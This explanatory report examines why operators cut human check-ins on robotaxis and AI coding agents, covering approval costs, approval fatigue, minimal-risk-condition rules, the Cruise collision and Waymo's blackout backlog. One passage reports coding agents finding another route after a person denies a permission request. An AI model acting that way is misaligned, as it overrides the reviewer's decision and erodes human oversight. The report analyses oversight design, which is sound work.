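# The economic pressure to remove human check-ins from autonomous agents

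## What a human check-in costs and what replaces it

A human check-in, or intervention point, is a place in an autonomous agent's operation where a person can or must approve, correct, redirect or stop it. Robotaxis, delivery drones, coding agents and customer service agents all have them. The operator, the company that runs the agents and pays their human supervisors, bears a cost each time an agent stops for a check-in. It can cut that cost by having the agent handle the situation alone. The effect on safety depends on what the person was doing and how well they were doing it.

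On the morning of January 12, 2026, a driverless Jaguar from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, approached a school bus from the opposite direction in Austin, Texas. The bus was loading students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, and the car stopped. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff a prompt: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A person in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the stop.

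Handing a decision to a person, as the car did here, is called an escalation. A reviewer is anyone who answers a check-in, whatever their job title. The reviewer in Novi was a remote assistant, someone who advises a driverless vehicle from elsewhere and normally does not drive it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the assistants respond to requests from the car, which can use or reject their advice. A fallback is what the system does by itself when its normal course fails or no person answers.

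Check-ins also differ in timing. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) identifies three common patterns in software agents: a person approves each consequential action beforehand, a person reviews the result afterwards, or the agent runs alone until a risk signal makes it stop and ask. The Austin prompt followed the last pattern.

### What the person is there to do

The most ordinary reason for a check-in is that the machine is stuck. The newsletter Changing Lanes gives the example of a construction zone where cones narrow two lanes to one, but some cones are out of line and others have fallen over, so it is hard to tell which lane is closed. A person working remotely can look at the scene and advise the car. A fallback can fully replace this kind of check-in, because nobody loses anything by the person's absence if better software reads the cones correctly or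 the car takes another street.

Other check-ins are meant to catch harmful actions before they happen. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace this role to aviation. A fallback can only partly replace the person in this role. A drone that loses its radio link can detect the loss and fly home, but a coding agent about to delete the wrong directory usually has no fault to detect, because the command matches its plan. In that case nothing triggers the fallback, so the check has to come from outside the agent.

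A check-in can also supply authority. Mitchell and her co-authors connect this role with the debate on autonomous weapons, in which a person must authorise the consequential act. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) also lists human authority as a ground for review, alongside contextual judgment and clarification of intent. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives smaller, everyday cases, in which two agents in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, are waiting on the same person. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day for a sales report, and the other whether a shopper may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. No fallback can replace a check-in of this kind, because software may guess the shop's discount policy correctly but has no authority to set it.

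People do delegate authority to software, for instance with a standing permission to buy anything under $100. But somebody exercised authority in setting that limit, so the check-in happened earlier. Likewise, an agent that finds the discount rule in old project records is retrieving a decision that a person already made. Somebody also has to decide when to raise the limit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends human decisions at "defined intervention points", with fewer approvals as agents demonstrate reliability. Somebody with authority still has to judge when an agent has demonstrated enough.

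One prompt can serve several purposes at once. In Austin the car had to get moving, and it also had to avoid passing a loading bus. Had it simply stayed put until the bus left, it would have lost some time and broken no law. The check-in produced a worse result than the crudest fallback would have. (The same fallback would also leave a car sitting in front of any parked bus that its software misread, which is presumably one reason to ask.)

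### What asking costs

The payroll cost of a check-in is the reviewer's time. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. A company can run at that ratio only if its cars seldom send requests for help.

The agent's idle time is a separate cost, and for software it is often the larger one. Both Codex agents in the example above stopped work until the person responded. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the same problem with its own coding agent, where a user cannot start a large task and walk away if every file change and command needs approval. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a customer whose work across several code repositories used to stall on requests for folder access.

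However, agents can spend less time idle without removing the human check. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes an approval request that does not block the agent. The system saves the exact state of the proposed action and sends the request to an approver while the agent works on other tasks. If the approver says yes, the action resumes from the saved state with its parameters unchanged. This removes much of the waiting but does not change the approver's workload.

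Interrupting a person is a burden even when the answer takes a second. Wang and colleagues' model assigns one penalty for notifying the person and another for the time spent answering, so a question the agent withdraws before anyone reads it still incurs the first. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that a growing number of heavy users feel "mentally fried" from supervising several fast-moving agents. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Most said that agents lightened their workload, yet many found supervision mentally demanding. The paper also notes that not interrupting can add work, because an agent that continues under a wrong assumption does things that someone must later undo.

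Finally, the operator has to staff for peaks, because machines in the same place tend to need help at the same time. Waymo counted 829 of its vehicles operating at some point in the area affected by the San Francisco power cut of December 20, 2025. The cars can treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation first. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society quotes Waymo's admission that the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests and a backlog. If 829 cars each sent one question at the same time, 70 assistants would face about twelve apiece. An operator that hires enough people for such a peak pays them to sit idle on most other days.

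All of this gives operators a reason to reduce human check-ins. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, observes that effective oversight, even where possible, can be expensive for the companies that deploy agents and can undercut the autonomy that makes agents worth buying.

### The five substitutes

An operator that wants fewer check-ins has five main things to put in their place.

| Substitute | What the system does | What it takes from the reviewer |
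|---|---|---|
| Retry | Repeats the failed step or tries another route | The news that the first attempt failed |
| Graceful degradation | Continues with reduced function | The choice of what to give up |
| Safe stop | Comes to rest in a stable state | The chance to decide before the machine halts |
| Return to base | Abandons the task and goes back to a depot or launch point | The choice between finishing the task and dropping it |
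| Automated approver | Allows or blocks an action by means of software, often another AI model | The verdict on the action |

In vehicles, the stable stopped state is called the minimal risk condition and has its own legal meaning. The industry's definition of a level 4 vehicle, which is how Waymo classifies its cars, already includes this fallback. The system should manage its own failures and stop safely, so no driver has to take over.

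Retrying, degrading, stopping and returning all begin when the machine detects a problem. They suit a machine that is stuck, but they help against harm only when the machine can detect the cause, such as a lost link or a failed sensor. An automated approver examines actions the agent proposes without having detected a problem, so it is the only substitute on the list that competes with the human reviewer at catching unnoticed mistakes.

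Retries need care because software can treat a person's refusal as another failed step. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, found that agents are designed to look for an alternative path after a denial. One interviewee refused several requests, watched the agent continue by another approach, and could not tell whether it still respected the boundary. A second approach is helpful if the reviewer objected only to a clumsy method, but if the reviewer meant that the action should not happen at all, the retry overrides that decision, which is the only part of the check-in that software cannot supply.

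### When asking pays

Suppose that an agent proposes an action which will go ahead unless someone stops it. Let p be the chance that the action is harmful, d the chance that the reviewer catches it if it is, L the loss if it goes through, and c the full cost of asking, including idle time, interruption and a share of the staffing for peaks. Asking prevents an expected loss of p × d × L. The operator should therefore ask when

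p × d × L > c.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a related rule, which compares the cost of reviewing an action with the expected harm from leaving it unreviewed. The simplest version calls for reviewing every action if the harm exceeds the cost, and none otherwise. This version in effect assumes that the reviewer never misses (d = 1), and its result depends heavily on that assumption.

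Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful (p = 0.001), each harmful action loses $2,000, and each question costs $1. Half of that dollar pays for a minute of a reviewer's time at $30 an hour, and the rest covers the other costs. Without any check, the expected loss is $2 per action. A reviewer who catches 90% of harmful actions saves an average of $1.80 per question. One who catches 15% saves only $0.30, so the operator loses an average of $0.70 each time the agent asks. Asking breaks even when the reviewer catches half of harmful actions (d = 0.5). The 90% and 15% rates are invented, but they are close to the 89% for an automated approver and 13.6% for human testers in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

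So if the reviewer is inattentive, removing the check-in is rational even for an operator that would pay for all the damage. Even conscientious reviewers can become inattentive. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* gave up on reading permission requests because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. This decline is usually called approval fatigue, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as people no longer looking closely at what they approve.

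The frequency of questions therefore also affects the value of each one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a finite budget that every escalation draws on. Design advice tends to leave out this limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers five criteria for interrupting a person: whether the action is reversible, how far its effects reach, how confident the agent is about the user's intent, what the action costs, and whether it is new in that context. In the rule above, reversibility, reach and cost relate to L, confidence and novelty relate to p, and none of the five measures d.

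Removing the check is also sometimes right by anyone's accounting. With the same attentive reviewer and $2,000 loss, the check costs more than it saves once the agent improves enough that fewer than one action in 1,800 is harmful. An automated approver can have the same effect. If it already blocks 90% of harmful actions, and a person's misses are independent of its misses, adding an attentive reviewer is worth only $0.18 per action. The review would be worth its $1 cost if the loss were $20,000, which suggests keeping people for the few actions with very large stakes.

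The rule works in reverse for a machine that has already stopped. In Austin, staying stopped was safe, and the danger came from the human's answer. For a stopped car, the benefit of asking is that it can start moving again sooner, and the possibility of a wrong "go ahead" counts against asking.

### Whose loss counts

L is the sum of the loss to the operator and the losses to everyone else. An operator that considers only its own finances will include only its own loss in the rule.

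If the operator bears $500 of the $2,000 and strangers bear the other $1,500, asking the attentive reviewer (d = 0.9) is worth 0.001 × 0.9 × $500, or $0.45, to the operator. It is still worth $1.80 to everyone taken together. Asking costs $1, so the operator removes a check that society would keep, even though nobody has miscalculated and the reviewer is good at the job.

With these numbers, the operator would keep the check if it bore more than about $1,111 of the loss, or if the cost of asking fell below $0.45. Fines, liability and the threat of a recall raise the operator's share of the loss, while approval requests that let the agent continue with other work lower the cost of asking.

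The school bus case shows how uneven the split can be. The empty car put the students boarding the bus at physical risk, while the operator faces only regulatory risk. Waymo had already notified the US road safety regulator in December 2025 of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported in November that the regulator was examining whether the update had fixed the problem, since most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished installing it. Such regulatory pressure slowly shifts part of the public's loss to the company. The split is harder to predict for AI agents in general. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists how to assign liability for harm by agents as an open problem for policymakers, especially when several agents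 interact and it is hard to establish which of them failed.

Who pays for a check-in can also vary. A robotaxi company pays its own remote assistants. With coding agents, the developer who uses the tool is often also the reviewer, as Mitchell and colleagues emphasise, and the developer's employer pays for the interruption. The vendor is affected only when customers tire of the prompts, but that has evidently been enough to make vendors act.

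### What the rule leaves out

The rule values a check-in only for the harm it prevents on that occasion, but the reviewer's answers also provide useful information. Mitchell and colleagues note that these answers can serve as training data, so one answer about fallen cones may spare the fleet many later questions. Refusals also help the operator estimate p, the rate at which its agents propose something harmful. An operator that stops asking has to rely on audits or accidents instead. But if reviewers click through prompts without reading them, the information is unreliable, and a system that learns from past approvals will learn to allow actions that nobody checked.

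The rule's second omission is skill. It takes d as given, but d depends on practice. Mitchell and colleagues draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation leaves operators least prepared when they most need to step in, because they no longer do the routine work that kept them competent. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6% lower after some months of working with AI support. People also monitor a system poorly when they expect it to work, a problem known as automation complacency. If an operator removes nine check-ins out of ten, the remaining one may therefore be less effective than before. But keeping all ten invites approval fatigue, so removing check-ins can raise or lower d, and no single value of d is adequate.

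The last omission is that failures can be connected. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* covers one form of this, in which an unreviewed error feeds into later unreviewed actions. Let a be the share of actions that go ahead without review, h the expected harm from one of them (p × L in the notation above), and β the strength with which errors spread. The expected cost per action is then (1 − a)c + ah(1 + βa), and the all-or-nothing answer no longer always holds. When h is below c, the share of unreviewed actions that minimizes cost is (c − h)/(2βh), if that is less than 1. With h at three-tenths of the cost of review and β at 1.5, the share is 0.78, so a person should still review about a fifth of the actions, even though a review costs more than three times the expected harm of a single unreviewed action.

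Failures can also be connected by a shared cause. If a thousand machines each take one action a day and p is 0.001, the fleet averages one failure a day. The failures might be spread out at about one a day, or there might be none for years until all thousand machines fail on the same morning, perhaps because they run the same software. The rule leads to the same decision in both cases, even though a thousand cars blocking a city at once can do far more than a thousand times the damage of one. Bengio and colleagues warn that agents built on the same base model may fail together, but note that evidence from deployed systems is still limited. A reviewer who sees the same odd request three times in ten minutes might raise the alarm early. But the San Francisco backlog showed that reviewers can also be overwhelmed together, on the same day and for the same reason as the machines.

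## The safe stop in vehicle rules

Vehicle rules use the safe stop to separate automated cars that need a driver from those that do not. The distinction comes from J3016, a document from the engineering standards body SAE International that sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (automated driving wherever a person could drive).

### Levels 3 and 4

A level 3 system does all the driving under certain conditions, such as slow traffic on a motorway. J3016 calls these conditions the operational design domain. The fallback is a person, who has to be ready to take over whenever the system requests it. A level 4 system such as Waymo's also has a limited domain, but it has to reach the minimal risk condition without help, so the passengers can be asleep or the car can be empty.

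Despite its name, a minimal risk condition only has to reduce the risk of a crash, not make it as low as possible. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) reproduces the J3016 definition, a condition that makes a crash less likely when the vehicle cannot or should not finish its trip. The glossary entry from the British standards body, BSI, *Minimal risk condition* (2020), first described a state in which the likelihood of a collision is minimised. Five months later, BSI changed this to a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. The UN's newer term, mitigated risk condition, is more accurate.

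This requirement lets a company run driverless cars with one remote assistant for many of them. Suppose each car needs a person for one minute an hour, at random times, and one assistant covers 43 cars, which is roughly Waymo's ratio. When a car requests help, the chance that at least one of the other 42 needs help at the same moment is 1 − (59/60)^42, or about 51%. If the cars were level 3 and the assistant were their fallback, about half of the requests would come from a moving car that might have nobody to take it over. A level 4 car stops, or stays stopped, until the assistant is free. The assistant can therefore be slow, busy or briefly absent without causing a crash, as long as the stop itself is safe.

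So the ratio depends more on how well the car can stop than on how skilled the remote staff are. A shortage of staff then leaves a queue of stationary cars, as in San Francisco in December 2025. Developers also assign Level 4 to their own systems, and J3016 includes no test of whether the label is accurate.

### From fault to recovery

A fallback begins when there is a reason to abandon the trip. BSI's examples are a mechanical breakdown, a failure of the driving system, departure from the operational design domain, and a human driver who does not respond to a request to take over. A UK paper of September 2026 for the UN working group on automated driving adds collisions and remote termination, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises drafting papers on vehicle regulation. Remote termination means disabling the system from a distance until further notice. In every case, the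 system or somebody watching it must notice the problem.

The system then chooses a manoeuvre. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) classifies the options and sets out principles for choosing between them. Its first part covers two simple ones, the straight stop, in which the vehicle brakes without steering, and the in-lane stop, in which it keeps following its lane as it slows. Pulling over is harder because the system has to check whether the next lane is clear, steer across it, and judge whether the shoulder has room for the car.

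A fault may remove the abilities a car needs to stop safely. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* (2021) therefore argues for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions to cope with the different ways a system can degrade. A car with a failing engine and good sensors might still coast to the shoulder, while a car that cannot see to its right should probably stop in its lane. The consortium's 2019 paper likewise varies the stopping behaviour with the state of the vehicle and the road.

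A stopped car has to stay still and be visible. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises guidance proposed for the UN rules, under which the car should come to a full stop with the parking brake on and could also turn on its hazard lights.

Recovery is the least settled step. Somebody has to decide whether the car may continue, look after any passengers, and send a crew if the car cannot move. The UK paper lists the duties that follow a stop among its open questions, along with whether the driving system should switch itself off. A new Chinese standard resolves part of this for level 3 cars by requiring someone to restart the powertrain before the system can become active again. In practice, a safe stop often postpones the check-in instead of removing it. The person has minutes instead of seconds to respond, but the car occupies part of the road in the meantime.

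### The UN rules of 2026

On June 24, 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved two parallel texts on automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global technical regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

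Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* forecast that it would take effect in roughly a month, but the formal notice the United Nations (2026) sent to the treaty's members on July 30 gives them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that the global technical regulation, by contrast, should lead each country to start a national process to incorporate all or part of it, and that a country must explain in writing if it decides it cannot. The text therefore binds no American robotaxi company until NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, acts on it. The European Union already has its own approval rule for fully automated vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*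 (2022).

Both UN texts leave much to the manufacturer. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe within its domain. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, found no objective, quantitative performance requirements in the draft global regulation. Consumer Reports (2026) warned NHTSA that without independent evaluation a safety case could become a formality, with the manufacturer alone deciding whether its system is safe enough.

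The rules distinguish two types of driving feature, which correspond roughly to levels 3 and 4. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle security company, calls them ADSF-1, which needs a "fallback user" to resume control on request, and ADSF-2, which does not. If the fallback user of an ADSF-1 feature is absent or doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition. The UN rules therefore require even a car with a driver to be able to stop on its own, which J3016 does not require at level 3. It is still somewhat unclear when this duty begins. In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group proposed stating explicitly that an ADSF-1 feature must fall back if too little time remains for a safe handover, because they were concerned that an unprepared person might otherwise be given control of a moving car.

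Under the proposed guidance, the rules determine when a mitigated risk condition is necessary, but not how the vehicle reaches it or where it ends up. Its four examples of end states are stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway, and driving to the nearest parking spot. The manufacturer has to describe the possible end states in its safety case. A late amendment, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, has the manufacturer describe how the feature responds to failures, whether through a fallback, redundant or diverse systems, or the withdrawal of some automated functions.

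The drafters knew that this part was incomplete. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in April 2026 experts recommended leaving out an explanation of end states because the group had not fully explored how the two feature types would differ. Canada has since proposed requiring the system to select a mitigated risk condition as well as try to reach one. A successor group was due to hold its first meeting in The Hague from December 7, 2026, with draft amendments due by January 2029.

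### When a bad stop goes unreported

Manufacturers must report on their vehicles after deployment. Consumer Reports describes three layers of reporting in the draft: prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on wider trends. The listed occurrences include a failure to achieve a mitigated risk condition when one was necessary.

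According to SAE's *ADS: Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026), that item does not require a report when the car achieves the condition in an unsafe place, because the regulation does not define an unsafe place. It also does not require one when the car achieves the condition but conflicts occur along the way.

Later drafting supports SAE's reading. In July 2026 the experts revising the guidance removed its provisions on the choice of stopping place. They added a test under which the system fails if it does not reach a safe state in the way the manufacturer's safety case describes. If the safety case says the car will brake in its lane after losing certain sensors, the manufacturer has nothing to report under this item when the car does so, even if it stops just past a blind bend. The experts postponed deciding what to do when the stopping place contributes to a collision before the car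 has moved away.

Other reporting duties narrow the gap. A paper in GlobalAutoRegs notes that collisions are reportable in any case as critical occurrences. Guidance proposed for the July session, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would make repeated departures from the driving requirements reportable too. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) interprets one of those requirements to mean that both types of feature must aim for a safe place that complies with traffic rules when the car leaves its domain. A fleet that regularly stops on railway crossings should therefore show up in the reports. A single car that stops on a crossing and drives off without a collision probably would not, although a regulator would surely want to know about it.

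Consumer Reports asked NHTSA to require, in any American version of these rules, that each incident report state whether the system initiated a minimal risk condition and whether the company used remote assistance or remote operation. It also wants figures for miles driven, since a count of incidents means little without them.

### The stop a car can manage and the stop it owes

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has written extensively on J3016, traces the trouble to the standard's definition of the minimal risk condition. In a post for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, he notes that the condition can vary with the type and extent of the system's failure, so the requirement is weaker when the failure is worse.

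Smith would replace the term "minimal risk condition" with two terms. The attainable minimal risk condition is the best state the car can reach given the limits of its driving system, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The expected minimal risk condition is the state it should reach given only the limits of the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings, so shortcomings of the driving system do not lower the expectation.

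He tests the distinction on a car stopped in an active traffic lane. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driving system could get the car to the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is both attainable and expected. The same is true if a blizzard or a crash makes a narrow road impassable. If the car instead hits a deer and loses critical sensors, it may be unable to tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear, and stopping in the lane may be the best it can do. But the wheels and brakes still work and the shoulder is there, so the driving system has failed to reach the expected condition, which is a stop on the shoulder.

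A human driver blinded in the same accident might also stop in the lane. Smith answers that engineers can give a driving system spare sensors and backup power, but they can't redesign people. He counts such a stop as a failure, though not always as a reason to condemn the system, since safety engineering assumes that parts will sometimes fail.

The definition of "minimal risk condition" affects the boundary between levels 3 and 4. If it means whatever state the system can reach, then a system designed only to brake to a halt in its current lane always reaches it. That system needs no human fallback, so it qualifies as level 4. But a feature that stops the car when the driver fails to respond, without reliably moving it to the shoulder, has long been the standard example of level 3, so this loose definition eliminates level 3. Smith proposes that, at a minimum, the car must stop outside the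 active lane unless the vehicle or the surroundings prevent it. A developer who calls a feature level 4 promises that the system will do this reliably, while at level 3 the human driver has to do it when the system can't.

So a car designed to wait in a live lane for help may not be level 4, even if its maker says it is. A level 4 car that does so once, after an unusual loss of sensors, has failed on that occasion but may keep its classification. Smith does not say how often a feature can fail before it stops being reliable, and a regulator would need a number. He does concede that it is hard to separate the driving system from the rest of the vehicle. A brake actuator could belong to either, especially in a vehicle built from the start to drive itself.

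Smith's post does not discuss remote assistance, but its reasoning extends to it. If a car is stopped in traffic because its software is waiting for a person to confirm something, the vehicle works and the road is passable, so the only obstacle is the driving system's uncertainty. A pause of a few seconds is ordinary driving, and UN drafters clarified that waiting at a turn or slowing for a light does not count as unreasonable disruption of traffic. A wait of ten minutes is harder to defend. An operator that cuts remote staff and accepts longer waits in the lane is relying on stops that, by Smith's standard, a level 4 car should not need to make.

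China's new national standard for level 3 and 4 vehicles, GB 44721:2026, comes closer to his minimum than the UN guidance does. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a level 3 system must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre and must aim for the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. A level 4 system must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is. A system that can only brake in its lane would apparently fall short even at level 3. But the standard, at least as summarized, does not distinguish between severe failures in the driving system and those elsewhere, so the car in the deer example could still comply by stopping where it was. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 1, 2027, and to all types a year later. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that China's delegate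 told the UN drafting group that the national rules build on the global draft and add detail.

### Rules for the remote staff

The UN rules contain little about the people who respond when a stopped car needs help. WMG, a research department at the University of Warwick, counted 19 references to remote activity in the draft of Regulation No. 185, of which only remote termination was defined, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The working group listed remote assistance among the subjects the first version does not address. The UN rules therefore set no limit on how many cars one assistant may cover.

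A UK paper of October 2026 tries to clarify the vocabulary by separating remote termination from fleet management (observing the cars), remote assistance (giving information while the system keeps driving) and remote driving. It also suggests considering new requirements for how the driving system should perform when expected remote support does not arrive. This may be the most important missing rule for companies under pressure to cut staff.

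A manufacturer's safety case can describe how remote intervention works, but there has been some argument over whether departures from that description must be reported. One paper proposed deleting the reporting item on the grounds that it was not a requirement on the driving system, but the guidance proposed for July included it. Without the item, a company whose safety case assumed one remote assistant for every 20 cars could move to one for every 60 with no specific duty to report the change. NHTSA has listed remote assistance and operational oversight as a possible chapter of its new voluntary guidance, but the comment period runs until July 31, 2027.

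In 2021, Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles in approved operating areas. Each vehicle must have a technical supervisor, a human who can deactivate it during operation and approve manoeuvres for it. The supervisor does not have to watch continuously. If the car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for instance by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it must put itself in a minimal risk condition and propose a manoeuvre to the supervisor. The supervisor then decides whether to approve it, and the law does not let the software make that decision instead.

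The German act also covers mistakes by the supervisor. The car must check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies and refuse any that would endanger someone, stopping instead. In principle, such a rule would guard against an answer like the mistaken "No" that sent a Waymo car past a school bus in Austin, although the car would have to recognise the danger that its supervisor had missed. The car must also stop if the radio link fails, whereas a drone may have to fly home. The act calls this kind of stop a minimal risk condition and describes it as a stop in the safest possible place, with hazard lights on. The supervisor must then contact the passengers.

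The act sets no numerical limit on how many vehicles one person may supervise. China set one for robotaxis in December 2023, when its Ministry of Transport issued trial guidelines on the safety of automated transport services. With the local government's consent, a company running fully automated taxis in a designated area may use remote safety staff instead of people in the cars, but it needs at least one remote staff member for every three vehicles. GB 44721:2026 is a vehicle standard and does not by itself replace that staffing rule.

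A fleet of 3,000 cars, all on the road, would need 1,000 remote staff under the Chinese ratio, while Waymo had about 70 on duty for a fleet of that size. At $30 an hour per worker, remote staff would cost $10 for each hour a car operates under that ratio and about $0.70 at Waymo's staffing level. A fixed ratio also limits the savings from better software, since a company whose cars need half as much help must still employ as many people. But it leaves spare capacity for a day when many cars stop at once. The German approach gives the supervisor clear powers and duties, but the operator has to work out how many supervisors are enough.

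### The Cruise collision

All of these rules assume that stopping, preferably at the side of the road, is safer than carrying on. A collision in San Francisco on October 2, 2023, shows how this assumption can fail. At Fifth and Market Streets, a human-driven car struck a woman who was crossing and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked but hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

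The second movement was a fallback that no remote worker ordered. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull out of traffic after some collisions to avoid creating a further hazard. Exponent, an engineering firm hired to investigate, found that the car had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over. The woman's lower legs were visible to one of the car's cameras, but the software did not identify and track them as part of a person. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change their software so that they would stay put after a similar collision.

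The car correctly registered a collision, which was the trigger for the stop. It then chose the wrong manoeuvre, and that choice depended on the same perception software that had lost track of the woman. The fallback was therefore not independent of the system it backed up. Other kinds of pull-over have the same weakness, since a car that misjudges its surroundings while driving may also misjudge them while looking for somewhere to stop.

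The case is hard to fit into a simple ranking of stopping places. A shoulder is normally better than a live lane, and Cruise's car was pulling over to clear the lane. Smith's definition can cover this case, because a person under the car is part of the surroundings and makes the lane the right place to stay, but the car has to detect the person. A rule requiring cars to clear the lane whenever they physically can would have encouraged the wrong movement, while a rule against ever moving after a collision would leave some cars on railway tracks or beside a fire.

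A check-in before the second movement would have cost little. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in a thousand pull-overs after a collision would drag somebody, at a loss of $10 million, and that a remote assistant would notice through the cameras in half of those cases. Asking first then prevents an expected loss of $5,000 each time, far more than blocking a city lane for a minute or two usually costs. Collisions are also rare enough that the extra questions would hardly affect staffing. On a fast road at night, asking first could be the worse choice, because another vehicle might hit the stationary car while the assistant was looking. As in Austin, the decision to start moving again needed the better check, although here the software made it alone.

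The Cruise car ended up stationary after the pull-over, so on SAE's reading the manoeuvre would not count as a failure to achieve a mitigated risk condition, even though it injured someone. The collision would be reportable in its own right, but a report could still omit what the car did next, as Cruise's early reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging. The company agreed to a $1.5 million penalty from the agency in September 2024, and two months later to a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. Consumer Reports wants every form to include a question on whether the system initiated a minimal risk condition. Answering it would have required Cruise to address the pull-over directly.

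California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within a month of the collision, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise therefore lost far more than it paid in fines, but the losses came too late to influence how it designed the pull-over.

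## Waymo's remote assistants and the San Francisco blackout

Waymo classifies its cars as level 4, so they should be able to stop safely without help. They still send requests for help, and during the San Francisco blackout on December 20, 2025, they sent so many that Waymo's remote assistants fell behind. Waymo explained the normal process for these requests in a February 17, 2026, letter to US Senator Edward Markey, who had questioned seven companies about their remote staff.

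### How the cars ask

Waymo's remote assistants work from a shared pool rather than each watching a particular car. When the driving software encounters something ambiguous, it sends a request to the pool, which matches it with a free assistant whom Waymo has certified for that type of question. The questions range from whether the cabin is clean to which path to take around an obstacle. The assistant answers, usually within seconds, and returns to the pool. The software keeps control of the car throughout and may reject the advice. Waymo told Markey that the software resolves the vast majority of its requests by itself before anyone answers. The car may also send a request as a precaution, even when it could confidently proceed.

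A senior team in the United States handles collisions, police and towing. Its members can also prompt a stopped car to move from a fast lane onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, though as of February they had done this only in training. If a car loses its connection to the staff, it keeps driving until it finds a place to pull over.

About 70 assistants are on duty at any time for the fleet of 3,000. The workforce is split about evenly between the United States (Arizona and Michigan) and two cities in the Philippines. Waymo plans staffing using past requests by city and time of day, along with forecasts of trips and mileage. It told Markey that better software had materially reduced requests per mile, that it expected this improvement to continue, and that staffing levels would "change accordingly".

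Waymo did not disclose the rate of requests, but its other figures allow a rough estimate of the most its staff can answer. The fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour. Assuming each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 assistants can give at most 8,400 answers an hour, or an average of about one every 2.8 miles. They probably answer far fewer, since staff who worked constantly would have no spare capacity for a busy evening. The estimate excludes requests that the cars resolve before anyone answers.

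### December 20, 2025

A fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals began to go dark around noon. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services in the state, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had no notable trouble at the dark signals for the first few hours. The cars could resolve most questions alone, but one that asked an assistant to confirm that it could proceed waited at the intersection until somebody replied.

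At about 5 p.m. the confirmation requests rose well above their usual volume and the replies slowed. Some cars sat at dark intersections in traffic that was already bad. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and hurried to park its cars or call them back to the depot. It had started recalling some cars at about 3 p.m., but only because its own facilities had lost power.

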